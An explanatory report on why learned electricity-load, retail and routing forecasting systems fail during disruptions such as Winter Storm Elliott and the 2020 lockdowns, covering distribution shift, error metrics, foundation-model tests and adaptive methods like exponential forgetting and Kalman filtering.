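# How learned routing and demand-forecasting systems fail under disruption, and how operators guard against it

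## What do learned forecasting and routing systems do, and what is a disruption?

Learned forecasting and routing systems are computer programs that use past data to predict demand or journey times, then make plans based on those predictions. A demand forecast is a prediction of how much of a good or service people will want at a given place and time. For electricity, it is called a load forecast. Grid operators rely on these systems to estimate tomorrow's electricity use, retailers to decide how much stock to send where, hospitals to plan shifts, and navigation services to choose roads.

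A disruption is an event, such as a storm, lockdown, shortage or road closure, that makes demand, traffic or operating limits differ sharply from those in a model's training data (the past records it learned from). A model that performs very well on ordinary days can be badly wrong during a disruption, and its results on ordinary days may not reveal this.

### From data to decision

Electricity grids need demand forecasts because large power plants can take hours to start, so operators must schedule them in advance. PJM, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, forecasts load (electricity demand) hour by hour for the coming week. *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024), a study by three PJM analysts, compares four types of model for this job. Each model uses the calendar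 (month, weekday, hour, holiday), the weather at the hour being forecast (temperature, dew point, wind, cloud) and recent load, including the current load and the load at the same hour the day before. The model learns a formula from seven years of these records, then applies it to today's inputs to predict the load in megawatts for a particular future hour.

Operators then use experience and judgement to adjust the forecasts for the current and next day, according to PJM (2020). The adjusted forecasts feed into unit commitment, the decision about which plants will run the next day. PJM's day-ahead market closes at 11 a.m., and at 6 p.m. the company runs a further calculation to make sure that enough plants are committed. A forecast made at 10 a.m. for the last hour of the following day therefore reaches some 38 hours ahead and depends on a weather forecast that reaches equally far. In a training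 presentation, PJM (2023) lists weather forecast error among the causes of bad load forecasts, along with sudden changes in the weather, holidays, clock changes, rooftop solar panels and limited information about human behaviour.

According to PJM's *Load Forecasting*, forecasters aim to stay within 3% of actual use. If a forecast is too high, plants stand by unnecessarily, and if it is too low, the grid may lack reserves in an emergency. Forecasting too low is usually much worse, but the 3% target is the same in both directions.

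Retailers use demand forecasts to place stock, and hospitals use them to plan staffing. Amazon forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day from sales history, weather patterns and holiday schedules, then places stock in particular regions before customers order it. The company announced this model in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and credits it with a 20% improvement in regional forecasts for millions of popular items. The UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*, published in December 2025, describes a tool that predicts emergency-department attendance for the coming days and weeks from temperature forecasts, admissions and the day of the week. Fifty NHS organisations use it to plan shifts and beds.

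### Learned routing

Learned routing means choosing routes with the help of a trained model, and the phrase covers three quite different designs.

In the most familiar design, the model only predicts travel times. The program divides the road network into short segments, assigns each a predicted time, and runs an ordinary shortest-path search, which involves no learning, to find the quickest route. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) describes Google's version. The service keeps a database of typical speeds, such as 65 miles per hour on one Californian freeway in the early morning and 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. A model combines these with live speeds from people's phones to predict conditions up to 50 minutes ahead. This design is very widely used. Google Maps alone takes in more than five million traffic updates a second and ten million driver reports a day, according to *How we're reimagining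 Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026).

Drivers don't always take the quickest route, because they also avoid steep hills, bad surfaces and awkward turns. A second design learns these preferences by imitating drivers' choices. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system in which training adjusts a score for every road segment until the routes drivers took score better than the alternatives. Google can compute the scores in advance, then use a fast graph search to find the route with the best total when a request arrives. In a worldwide test, the quickest route exactly matched the driver's actual route on 39% of trips. Adding hand-designed penalties raised the figure to 43%, and the learned scores raised it to 50%. Google has applied the method at large scale in Maps. Predicted travel time is one of the inputs to the score, so a wrong travel-time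 prediction causes errors in this design too.

Delivery firms face a harder routing problem than motorists, and *Learning for routing* (Zhou, Lischka and colleagues, 2025) describes its two standard forms. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. The vehicle routing problem adds a fleet, a depot, an amount of goods for each customer and, commonly, a limit on what each vehicle can carry. A neural routing solver is a neural network that builds or improves such routes directly. Many versions choose one stop at a time until the tour is complete. The network learns either by copying another program's solutions or by trying tours and being rewarded for short ones.

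Learned routing systems compete with classical solvers, which are route-planning programs that search by hand-designed rules and need no training data. Zhou and colleagues note that recent classical solvers come close to the optimum on travelling salesman problems with millions of cities. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 344 neural methods and tests a selection on benchmark problems, but it discusses practical deployment as a future prospect.

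### Distribution shift

All of these models are built on the assumption that the data they receive in use will resemble their training data. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and it takes two main forms.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, and in the cases that matter here they fall outside the range of the training data. For example, an ice-cream kiosk's records might stop at 32 °C when a day reaches 40 °C. Sales may keep rising with the heat, or people may stay indoors. The records include no days that hot, so the forecast depends on the model's design. XGBoost, the method that Wu and colleagues found fastest and slightly more accurate than the others, adds up many small decision trees. Trees sort inputs into ranges and treat everything beyond the last dividing line alike, so the forecast for 40 °C would be close to the one for the hottest days in the records.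 A neural network would extend the curve past 32 °C in some direction, but there would be no data to show whether that direction was right.

Concept drift occurs when familiar inputs start to lead to a different outcome. For example, a café beside an office block sells 200 lunches on a mild Tuesday. The firm in the block then switches to home working, and the café sells 80 on the next mild Tuesday. A forecast based on weekday and weather would still be 200, because neither has changed.

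The same thing happened on a large scale in PJM. Wu and colleagues found that XGBoost improved the forecast in every large zone except Dominion, in and around Virginia, where 15 new data centres connected in 2023. Average data-centre load there rose from 2.7 gigawatts in 2022 to 3.2 in 2023. Load at a given hour and temperature was now higher than in the training years, and the analysts had to add a second model to estimate the bias of the first.

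Growth of that kind is a distribution shift but hardly a disruption, since it happens over years. Disruptions are abrupt and often combine the two forms, as when a winter storm brings record cold and also changes how people heat their homes. Distinguishing the two forms is still useful because an operator can check for unfamiliar inputs before acting on a forecast, while a changed relationship between inputs and outcome generally shows up only once the actual demand figures come in.

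### Measuring the error

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, in the same units as the forecast. If a bakery sells 50, 100 and 200 loaves on three days and the forecast misses by 10 each time, the MAE is 10 loaves. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of the errors when each is taken as a percentage of the true value. The bakery's errors are 20%, 10% and 5%, so the MAPE is about 11.7%.

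MAPE makes it possible to compare forecasts for a village with forecasts for a city, but it can give much larger errors to forecasts that are too high than to forecasts that are too low. If a shop expects to sell 100 units and sells 25, the error is 300%. If it expects to sell 25 and customers want 100, the error is only 75%, though the forecast missed by 75 units both times. The error of a forecast that is too low can never exceed 100%, however large the surge, so percentage errors from a surge in demand can't be compared directly with those from a collapse.

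The usual measure of a route is its optimality gap, the percentage by which it is worse than the best known or reference route. A 210-kilometre delivery round has a gap of 5% if the best known round is 200 kilometres. Ba and colleagues found that always driving to the nearest unvisited stop produced tours about 26% longer than the best known ones, while the classical solver LKH-3 stayed within 0.03%.

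A prediction interval gives a range, instead of a single number, that is meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. A hospital might forecast between 180 and 240 emergency patients tomorrow, with 90% probability. Over 100 days of such forecasts, the true count should fall inside each day's range on about 90 days. If it falls inside on only 70, the intervals' coverage is 70% and the ranges are too narrow.

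All of these figures are averages over many days, and averages can hide a disaster. Suppose a load forecast is off by 1% on 360 days of the year and by 10% on the other five. Its average error is

(360 × 1% + 5 × 10%) / 365 ≈ 1.1%.

A rival model that is off by 1.2% every day scores worse on this measure, even though it never misses badly. PJM's grid peaks at about 154,000 megawatts in summer, so a 10% miss there would be about 15,400 megawatts, the output of about fifteen large nuclear reactors. Wu and colleagues squared the errors before averaging them and then took the root, which gives large misses more weight. In this example, that method ranks the steady model first, with 1.2% against 1.5%, but a score of 1.5% still hides the 10% misses on five days. Coverage has the same weakness, because an interval can meet its 90% target over a year even if most of its misses happen during storms.

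Standard benchmarks report a forecasting model's average error on held-out data. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) argues that decision-makers need to know under which conditions a model fails and how badly. It proposes building test cases around named events of adjustable severity. It is a position paper and does not show that models chosen this way do better in real disruptions, but the arithmetic supports its criticism, since an average can hide large errors during rare events.

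### Time-series foundation models

Many forecasting models learn from one organisation's records. A time-series foundation model is instead pretrained on many data series and used on new ones without further training, which makes it attractive where there is little history to learn from. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic data points. Jain and Sen (2026) reported in *TimesFM-3* that the model ranked first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. Forecasting models are often compared with the seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same hour last week. On the eight short-range comparisons in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), TimesFM-3's errors were between 51% and 70% of the seasonal-naive forecast's.

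These models are good, and they are in commercial use. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells a demand-forecasting service that combines one with other models. It is much less clear which model is best. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) examined GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard with 128 entries, and found that its top ten were all pipelines that select or combine several forecasters for each series. They also found that the leaderboard's 28 datasets were enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 6.8 rank places, while neighbours in the top ten were typically 0.91 apart.

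None of this establishes how the models behave in a disruption. Pretraining on many series might help, since some of them will contain shocks. But Yang, Cao and Liu (2025) wrote in *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* that an earlier generation of these models often underperformed when the new series differed from the pretraining data. TimesFM-3 can use advance knowledge of holidays, promotions and weather forecasts, but few disruptions are scheduled. It also expresses its uncertainty as nine levels from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it doesn't estimate how far demand might exceed the 90th, which a grid operator would want to know in a cold snap.

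### Hours or weeks

What people can do about a disruption depends largely on how long it lasts. A model of daily sales gains one new observation a day, so a two-day storm provides at most two observations for retraining before it ends. Protection against such a short disruption has to come from live information, a safety margin, or a person who overrides the forecast. In navigation, Lau writes that Google Maps identifies closed roads from drivers' reports and local government notices.

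When a disruption lasts, models have time to learn the new traffic patterns. Worldwide traffic fell by up to half when lockdowns began in early 2020, and Google changed its models to prioritize patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones. Prioritizing recent weeks doesn't help when a bridge closed this afternoon, though incident reports would not have taught the models how rush hour changed during the lockdowns.

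Relearning can also make forecasts less accurate. When Sikder and Pillutla cut the history available to four open foundation models to 512 time steps, about three weeks of hourly data, the errors of two of them rose by 15%. A model that adapts quickly can also adapt to an event that has already ended. For example, Wu and colleagues included the previous day's load among their inputs, so demand from a storm can affect the forecast for the calm day after it. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate passing events from changes of regime, where a regime is a distinct operating condition such as free-flowing or congested traffic. On the first morning of a disruption, an operator often doesn't know which of the two is happening, whereas the designer of a benchmark knows which one each test case contains.

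## Why did electricity forecasts fall short in winter storms?

Winter Storm Elliott reached the central United States on December 21, 2022, covered the eastern two-thirds of the country just before Christmas, and had passed by December 26. That was too little time for any model to relearn demand from the storm itself. In Charleston, West Virginia, the temperature fell by 42°F (23°C) in six hours, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

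Weather forecasters were predicting severe cold by December 14, and many grid operators had warned power plants to prepare. Most of the operators' demand forecasts for December 23 and 24 were still too low. Power plants failed in record numbers, and several utilities in the Southeast resorted to rotating blackouts, disconnecting groups of customers to keep the grid stable.

### How far the forecasts missed

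FERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) reports that day-ahead forecasts of peak load in the hardest-hit area were too low by 17,773 MW in total for December 23, or 6.8% on average. Forecasts made two days ahead were 8.8% too low. For December 24, the day-ahead forecasts were too low by 10,033 MW, or 3.9%. The worst day-ahead miss by a single operator was 11.6%, whereas many operators aim to stay within 2% or 3%.

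The table compares forecast peaks with actual peaks for four large operators: PJM; MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South; the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), on the central plains; and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. The PJM figures come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). The others come from S&P Global (2023), which collected the operators' statements and reviews.

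| Operator | Day | Day-ahead forecast (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Shortfall (MW) | Shortfall as % of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Dec 23 | 126,968 | 136,010 | 9,042 | 6.6% |
| PJM | Dec 24 | 121,723 | 131,113 | 9,390 | 7.2% |
| MISO | Dec 23 | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5,883 | 5.6% |
| SPP | Dec 22 | – | 47,157 | – | about 9% |
| ERCOT | Dec 22 | 67,775 | 73,658 | 5,883 | 8.0% |
| ERCOT | Dec 23 | about 71,000 | 73,910 | about 3,000 | about 4% |

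SPP reported the error in its peak forecasts during the storm only as a percentage. The published shortfalls for MISO and ERCOT are identical, which is odd.

Published figures differ on how far PJM's peak demand on December 23 exceeded the forecast of 127,000 MW. S&P Global quoted a peak of roughly 140,500 MW and called it 8% above the forecast, but it would be nearly 11% above. PJM's own figure of 136,010 MW is 7% above the forecast and includes the electricity that customers would have used if PJM had not asked them to cut back.

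FERC and PJM also differ on December 24, with FERC putting the largest day-ahead forecast error at 5.0% and PJM's own figures giving 7.2%. PJM revised its forecast as the day approached, so the two percentages may be based on versions from different hours. A conference presentation by Sotkiewicz, an energy economist, lists an even lower forecast of 119,745 MW from 5:45 a.m. on December 23.

PJM's forecasts had been good until the storm. According to FERC, PJM's error for the daily peak passed 3% on only one day between December 1 and 23. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who once worked at FERC, told S&P Global that load forecasts should be judged by their misses rather than their average error.

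### Days with no precedent

To forecast a day colder than any in its records, a load model has to extrapolate, or extend the pattern it learned beyond the data.

Suppose a town's records cover temperatures from 50°F down to 20°F, and demand rises by 2 MW with each degree of cold, from 100 MW to 160 MW. A straight line fitted to those records gives 200 MW at 0°F. But many heat pumps switch on electric backup heaters in severe cold, so suppose each degree below 20°F adds 3 MW instead. Demand at 0°F is then 220 MW, and the forecast is 9% too low. Testing the line on past days would not reveal the problem, because it fits all of them perfectly.

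Forecasts can also fail when familiar conditions occur together for the first time. For example, severe cold might add 30 MW to demand on a working day, while a mild holiday might reduce it by 15 MW because offices close. A model that adds the two effects would forecast demand 15 MW above normal on a freezing holiday. If families stay home with the heating on, the increase may be closer to 30 MW. A model can't learn to correct this error from records that include no freezing holidays.

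PJM had trained its forecasting models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which included no cold as extreme as that of December 2022. S&P Global reported that the temperature in some areas dropped by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours, compared with a previous PJM record of 22°F (12°C) in 2014. Christmas Eve also fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016, so the training data had no example of one. PJM blamed the combination of a holiday and extreme weather for the unusually large forecast errors. Demand fell little overnight, and the lowest load on December 24 was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

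Other operators gave similar explanations. MISO's spokesperson said no December day in its historical data came close to the temperatures expected for December 23. SPP had too little data on extreme wind chill, and suspected its models had also lowered the forecast to account for predicted snow and ice that never came.

How unprecedented a day is depends partly on how far back the operator looks. PJM's peak of 136,010 MW during Elliott was not among its ten highest winter peaks, and PJM had met a load of 143,295 MW in February 2015. A three-year training window leaves out that day and the severe cold of 2014. MISO's comparison covered only Decembers, though a January cold snap might have had similar temperatures without the Christmas demand patterns. But older records come from a grid with fewer solar panels and data centres, and PJM retrains its models to keep up with such changes. A longer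 window would probably have helped somewhat, but it would not have contained a temperature drop as steep as Elliott's.

ISO New England, the region's grid operator, forecast its peak accurately. Its spokesperson couldn't point to a specific reason but noted that New Englanders depend less on electricity for heating. Temperatures there may also have been closer to normal, which would have given the model more comparable days. Both reasons fit the extrapolation explanation, though a single accurate peak could also be luck. The operator had more trouble forecasting off-peak hours because the Arctic air moved further east than projected.

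### Weather forecasts, software and staff adjustments

Inaccurate weather forecasts were another source of error, besides extrapolation. ERCOT (2023) reported that the cold front reached the major Texas cities several hours early and brought a sharper temperature drop than forecast. Even a load model that perfectly predicted how Texans' demand responds to cold would have been wrong if it received the wrong temperatures.

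ERCOT also had a software problem. After an upgrade on December 6, its main models subtracted the usual holiday reduction in demand twice. Staff noticed that the forecasts for December 23 and 24 were obviously too low and switched to backup models, but those forecasts were also too low. Itron, the software's supplier, disputed that the software was at fault and told S&P Global that ERCOT had not had a chance to test the changes thoroughly.

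The forecast for Christmas Day in Texas improved as the day approached. Five days ahead it was 47,961 MW, or 21% below the actual peak of 60,870 MW. One day ahead it was 58,262 MW, only 4% too low. An operator that must decide several days ahead may therefore face a much larger error than one that can wait until the day before. On the supply side, ERCOT's day-ahead wind forecasts were less accurate than usual during the storm, with a MAPE of 5.07% against 3.6% for the whole of December, while its solar forecasts were slightly better than usual.

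PJM's staff adjusted the models' forecasts, with mixed results. On December 22, forecasters and dispatchers raised the forecast peak for December 23 from 124,600 to 127,000 MW, which reduced the eventual error by about a fifth. When load ran below the forecast on the morning of December 23, the team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so on December 24. Their final forecast for December 24 was 121,723 MW, which was further from the actual peak than the preliminary figure of 124,000 MW.

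The morning readings on December 23 may have been low only because the cold front was still moving in, and load climbed throughout the day. Still, the team had reason to suspect a holiday effect, since PJM's forecasts for earlier holiday periods had tended to be too high and it had changed its process to correct for that.

FERC names inaccurate weather forecasts and the lack of recent, similar days as significant causes of the load-forecast errors, but its totals combine the two. One way to separate them is to rerun each load model with the actual temperatures and see how much error remains.

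### Were these machine-learning systems?

The systems at PJM and MISO learned from past data. PJM fed weather forecasts from three vendors into a suite of trained models and combined the results in a weighted average before staff made adjustments. MISO's spokesperson said the industry relies heavily on historical data for training.

The type of model these operators used is less clear. PJM's description of its process mentions models and an algorithm but doesn't specify whether they were neural networks, decision trees or conventional regressions. SPP used systems from General Electric and Enverus alongside its own. Itron supplies software used to forecast about 65% of peak load across nine North American grid operators, according to S&P Global, but that figure doesn't identify the method. The PJM analysts' comparison of machine-learning methods dates from 2024 and doesn't establish what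 PJM was using in December 2022.

This gap limits what anyone can conclude about particular methods. Decision trees give nearly flat forecasts beyond their training range, which would be too low in record cold. That could have contributed to these errors, but the operators' accounts don't show that it did.

### How much harm did the forecasts cause?

FERC found that 90,500 MW of generating capacity was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst point of the storm. This was 13% of the winter resources that planners had anticipated in the US part of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that links most of the eastern half of the continent. Operators in the Southeast cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, the largest controlled blackout in that grid's history. The Tennessee Valley Authority's cuts peaked at about 3,000 MW, and Duke Energy's rotating blackouts affected about 500,000 customers.

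The inquiry traced 96% of the plant failures to freezing, fuel problems, and mechanical or electrical faults. More than three-quarters of the freezing failures occurred at temperatures the plants should have withstood, according to their own documentation. FERC lists the low load forecasts among its key findings but does not estimate how much of the harm they caused. Dividing the forecast shortfall by the plant outages would not provide that estimate, because the two figures cover different areas and times.

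PJM's figures allow a rough estimate of how much forecast error and plant outages each reduced one grid's spare capacity. PJM began December 23 with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity and a forecast peak of about 127,000 MW, a margin of about 31,000 MW. The forecast error used up about 9,000 MW of this. Forced outages rose from about 13,400 MW before dawn to 33,000 MW by 6 p.m., which used up another 19,600 MW. Outages therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the lost margin and the forecast error for one-third. Either problem alone would have left PJM with more than 11,000 MW to spare. This estimate ignores exports and assumes that all the remaining plants could start in time. PJM avoided blackouts on both days, but it had to use emergency measures.

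When a forecast shows a comfortable surplus, the operator leaves slow-starting plants off, and if demand then exceeds the forecast, it is too late to start them. PJM committed no such plants in advance for December 23. That evening its operators considered about 3,000 MW of them, but none could have started in time. Another 1,692 MW was undergoing maintenance that PJM could interrupt only with 72 hours' notice. With an accurate forecast early enough, PJM might have had up to about 4,700 MW more, or half of the forecast error, provided that those plants worked.

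For the rest, PJM relied on quick-start turbines, with about 16,000 MW nominally available beyond those it had already scheduled. But many generators failed when PJM called on them, and in 92% of the forced outages PJM had less than an hour's notice or learned of the failure afterwards.

Low forecasts may also have made the outages worse. PJM found that 70.5% of the units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm had a forced outage. Starting more of them before the cold arrived might have exposed faults earlier or kept equipment warm, although rarely used plants may just be less reliable. Gas plants also need to buy fuel in advance, and FERC lists mismatched gas and electricity market timetables among the fuel problems. The inquiry recommended that operators consider committing plants to run several days ahead of extreme cold, partly so they can obtain gas.

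PJM's load forecast was 7% too low, but PJM made larger errors in other estimates that it based on past experience. Recent winters suggested that 5% to 10% of generation might fail in bitter cold, and 24% did. Although PJM had assumed that frozen wells would reduce Appalachian gas production by 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, the loss was closer to 10 billion. Firms that arrange for customers to reduce their electricity use had led PJM to expect cuts of about 7,400 MW on December 24, but PJM later estimated the actual reduction at 2,400 MW.

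### Texas in 2021 and 2022

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, cut off 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and estimates of the deaths range from over 200 to over 800. FERC attributed the power plant outages to generators unprepared for the cold and to failures in the natural gas supply. Former FERC chair Richard Glick told S&P Global that demand had also exceeded the forecasts.

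During Elliott, ERCOT's day-ahead forecast missed the December 22 peak by 8%, but operating reserves stayed above 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW threshold for declaring an emergency. The weather was milder than during Uri in 2021, with a low in Dallas of 11°F (−12°C) compared with −2°F (−19°C). ERCOT had also inspected plants for winter readiness and arranged for some gas plants to store fuel on site. Cold or fuel problems caused about 4,500 MW of the outages during Elliott. The same percentage error would have been far more dangerous with fewer working plants.

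Uri also distorted the records that future models learn from. ERCOT's highest recorded hourly load during the storm was 69,812 MW, but it later estimated that the peak would have been 76,819 MW if customers had not lost power. A model trained on the recorded figure would underestimate demand in extreme cold by about 9%, and would probably repeat that error in the next storm.

### What operators changed after Elliott

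One of FERC and NERC's 11 recommendations is for operators to improve their short-term load forecasts for extreme cold and share methods that work. Most concern power plants, gas supplies and coordination between the gas and electricity industries. That emphasis fits the evidence on what caused the blackouts.

PJM made 30 recommendations of its own and hired an independent party to examine its load forecasting. It also planned to review the conditions under which it schedules extra reserves. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) records that it had completed some of these actions before the winter of 2023–2024. ISO New England responded to criticism of its winter forecasts by adding cities to its weather forecasts, which might help it detect a front that moves further than expected. These steps do not provide examples of weather that has not yet occurred.

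### Tests of foundation models on grid data

Time-series foundation models might help with that last problem if their pretraining data include similar shocks. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) tested five such models on Texas data from 2017 and 2018. Without further training, the models had average day-ahead load errors between 7.8% and 12.3% of peak load, which Za'ter and Hodge judged far too high for running a grid.

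The models in that test received past load but no weather data. They had about two days of history at most, so they couldn't compare a day with the same day of the previous week.

Further training on a full year of Texas data reduced the foundation models' errors to between 2.8% and 3.1%, compared with 3.6% and 3.8% for two conventional neural networks trained from scratch. With only a fifth of the training data, the foundation models had errors of 5.1% to 5.3%, and the conventional networks 8.4% to 9.2%. Pretraining therefore seems most useful where local records are short. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) likewise found that transformers, the type of neural network behind many foundation models, outperform established methods. But the errors that Za'ter and Hodge report are averages over months of both ordinary and unusual weather, so they can't show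 which model would do best in a storm.

Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, separated unusual hours from the rest, though they forecast prices instead of load. They tested the models on data from 2025, mostly to avoid the common problem of testing pretrained models on data that may have been in their training set. They defined a price spike as any price in the lowest or highest 5% of the year.

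The best foundation model, Chronos 2, had a mean absolute error of 3.7 in normal hours and 7.7 during spikes. CING-LEAR, a specialised electricity-price model, did about equally well, with 3.8 and 7.6. Averaging their two forecasts gave the lowest errors, 3.6 and 7.2, but the error still doubled during spikes. The errors of some other neural networks grew much less, but only because they were already large in normal hours. For example, one network's error rose from 7.7 to 9.0.

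These spikes cover a tenth of all hours and include very low prices as well as very high ones, so most are much less extreme than Elliott. In the same study, giving Google's TimesFM 2.5 data on load, solar power and fuel prices reduced its error during spikes from 10.7 to 9.2 but slightly increased its error in normal hours. Errors in a load forecast can also carry over into a price model that depends on it. On a day like December 23, 2022, the model would start from a load figure thousands of megawatts too low.

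## Can a model relearn demand during a disruption that lasts for weeks?

Forecasters had far more time to respond to the lockdowns of spring 2020 than to Winter Storm Elliott. France's first lockdown ran from March 17 to May 10, so forecasters could collect weeks of new observations before it ended. The lockdowns also make a fairly good natural experiment for comparing ways to update a model trained on earlier years, because they began abruptly, on known dates, and left power plants and meters intact.

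*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) reports that electricity use fell by up to 21% in New York City and 25% in Italy. It also compares the day-ahead forecasts that grid operators published for a sample of days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were 1.28% too high in 2019 and 5.39% too high in 2020, even though people there had by then been at home for about a month and the operator had already adjusted its forecasts by hand. Germany's forecast error shrank, from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high.

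### How a learned pattern breaks

EDF, the main French electricity supplier, normally forecasts national load with a mean absolute percentage error of about 1%. In the first weeks of lockdown, the error was around 5%, and staff had to correct the forecasts themselves. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, traced much of the problem to demand following a Saturday-like pattern every day because offices and shops were closed.

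A model that receives yesterday's load as an input can still make errors after demand drops, because it has learned how each day's load normally relates to the previous day's. Suppose a town uses 100 MW on each working day, 85 MW on Saturdays and 80 MW on Sundays. The model learns that Monday's load is 1.25 times Sunday's and that Saturday's is 0.85 times Friday's. If a lockdown then holds the load at 80 MW every day, the model forecasts 100 MW for Monday, which is 25% too high, and 68 MW for Saturday, which is 15% too low. Its forecasts from Tuesday to Friday are still right.

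The French model went wrong in much the same way. When Obst and colleagues let it refit itself to lockdown data, the coefficients linking each working day's load to the previous day's fell, with Monday's falling the most, while Saturday's coefficient rose sharply.

### Retraining and mobility data

Retraining on data from the disruption did not reliably improve forecasts when Chen and colleagues tested it in 12 regions of the United States and Europe. They trained one neural network on data from 2018 and 2019, and another of the same design only on data from February 15 to April 30, 2020. They tested both on the first half of May. The retrained network did worse in seven of the 12 regions. In Boston its error was 15.3%, compared with 6.6% for the old one, while in France its error was 8.3%, compared with 22.7%. Averaged over all the regions, the two networks' errors were nearly equal, at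 11.3% and 11.4%. Eleven weeks is very little data for a neural network, and the retrained networks were noticeably less accurate in the second test week than in the first, which suggests that they had overfitted to a few weeks in spring.

Retraining also failed in New York City. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021) updated existing models with new observations two weeks after the state declared an emergency. A neural network's error had risen from 3.10% in normal times to 8.63% in lockdown, and with the update it was 8.73%. The error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, was 8.20% with or without the update. The problem here was probably the opposite one, that two weeks of new data carried little weight beside a long record of normal demand.

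Both groups had more success with a new input, mobility data. During the pandemic, Apple published daily counts of requests for directions, and Google published figures for visits to shops, workplaces and stations, each relative to a baseline from early 2020. These data measure how people's movement changed, and they can also track a gradual reopening. Nobody publishes mobility forecasts, so a demand forecast for tomorrow has to use today's mobility figure.

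Adding mobility data brought the average error in the 12 regions down to 5.4%. Chen and colleagues then trained the networks for several regions together. The networks shared their first three layers, which learned from the pooled data, and kept separate final layers for each region's habits. Because the regions were at different stages of lockdown, the pooled data were more varied than any single region's, and the average error fell to 3.1%. In New York City, Ruan and colleagues kept the old neural network and added a linear correction based on the previous day's mobility, which reduced its error from 8.63% to 5.25%. Counts of confirmed Covid cases were a less reliable input, improving the neural network's forecasts somewhat but making the random forest's worse.

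These gains would have been smaller in a control room, because the models used for comparison were weak. The old network's error of 22.7% for France is several times that of EDF's standard model. Even the best mobility network had an error of 4.1% there. Adaptive versions of the EDF model got below 2% without mobility data, over a period that includes the same fortnight, though they had the advantage of observed temperatures. In New York State, Wang and Wang (2021) found in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* that networks given mobility data had errors of 4.8% to 5.3%, compared with 4.0% to 4.3% for networks given weather data.

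For the simplest remedy in that study, Wang and Wang trained their networks only on weekends from before the lockdown, using no lockdown data. This cut the ten-week error of the LSTM, a common type of network, from 5.32% to 3.85%. An operator could do this on the first morning of a lockdown, but someone would have to guess correctly that people will behave as they do at weekends. Adding each new week of lockdown data to the weekend data raised the LSTM's error over the whole period to 4.26%, mainly because the errors soared in the seventh week.

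### Adjusting an old model step by step

Obst and colleagues kept what EDF's type of model had learned and changed as little of it as possible. It is a generalised additive model, which means that it adds up separate effects:

load = constant + f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of year) + … + random error.

Each f is a smooth curve learned from data. The model also has terms for the day of the week and for the load one day and one week earlier. The researchers fitted 48 such models, one for each half-hour of the day, to French data from 2012 to August 2019.

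A few weeks of lockdown can't redraw all these curves. The researchers therefore froze their shapes and put an adjustable multiplier θ in front of each:

forecast = θ₀ + θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

If offices close, for example, the temperature curve may keep its shape while its effect shrinks by a fifth. About ten multipliers can express changes like this, and a model can feasibly learn ten numbers quickly.

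**Exponential forgetting** is the simplest way to learn the multipliers. At each step, the method picks the multipliers that would have minimized the sum of past squared errors, with each squared error weighted by e^(−μa), where a is its age and μ is the forgetting factor. If the weights halve every 14 days, lockdown days hold 29% of the total weight after one week and 75% after four. If they halve every 90 days, the share after four weeks is 19%. The researchers chose μ by testing values on the last year of their training data, so it suited calm conditions. Forgetting reduced the error in the first month of lockdown from 4.83% to 3.94%.

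**The Kalman filter** also keeps a running measure of how uncertain the multipliers are. Let θ be the list of multipliers, f the list of effects for the time in question, and y the actual load. P is the uncertainty of the multipliers, σ² the size of the ordinary random variation in load, and Q the amount by which the multipliers may drift from one observation to the next. After each observation, the filter calculates

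K = P f / (fᵀ P f + σ²)

new θ = θ + K (y − θᵀ f)

new P = P − K fᵀ P + Q.

The forecast is θᵀ f, so the bracket in the second line is the forecast error. The gain, K, sets how much of that error goes into correcting the multipliers.

For example, a model might have a single multiplier, the average level of demand, which it currently estimates at 60 GW. If P is 1 and σ² is 9, the gain is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If demand on the first day of lockdown is 50 GW, the estimate moves by a tenth of the error, to 59 GW. If the gain stays at 0.1, the filter will take about a week to cover half the drop. A low gain is right in normal times, when most errors are noise.

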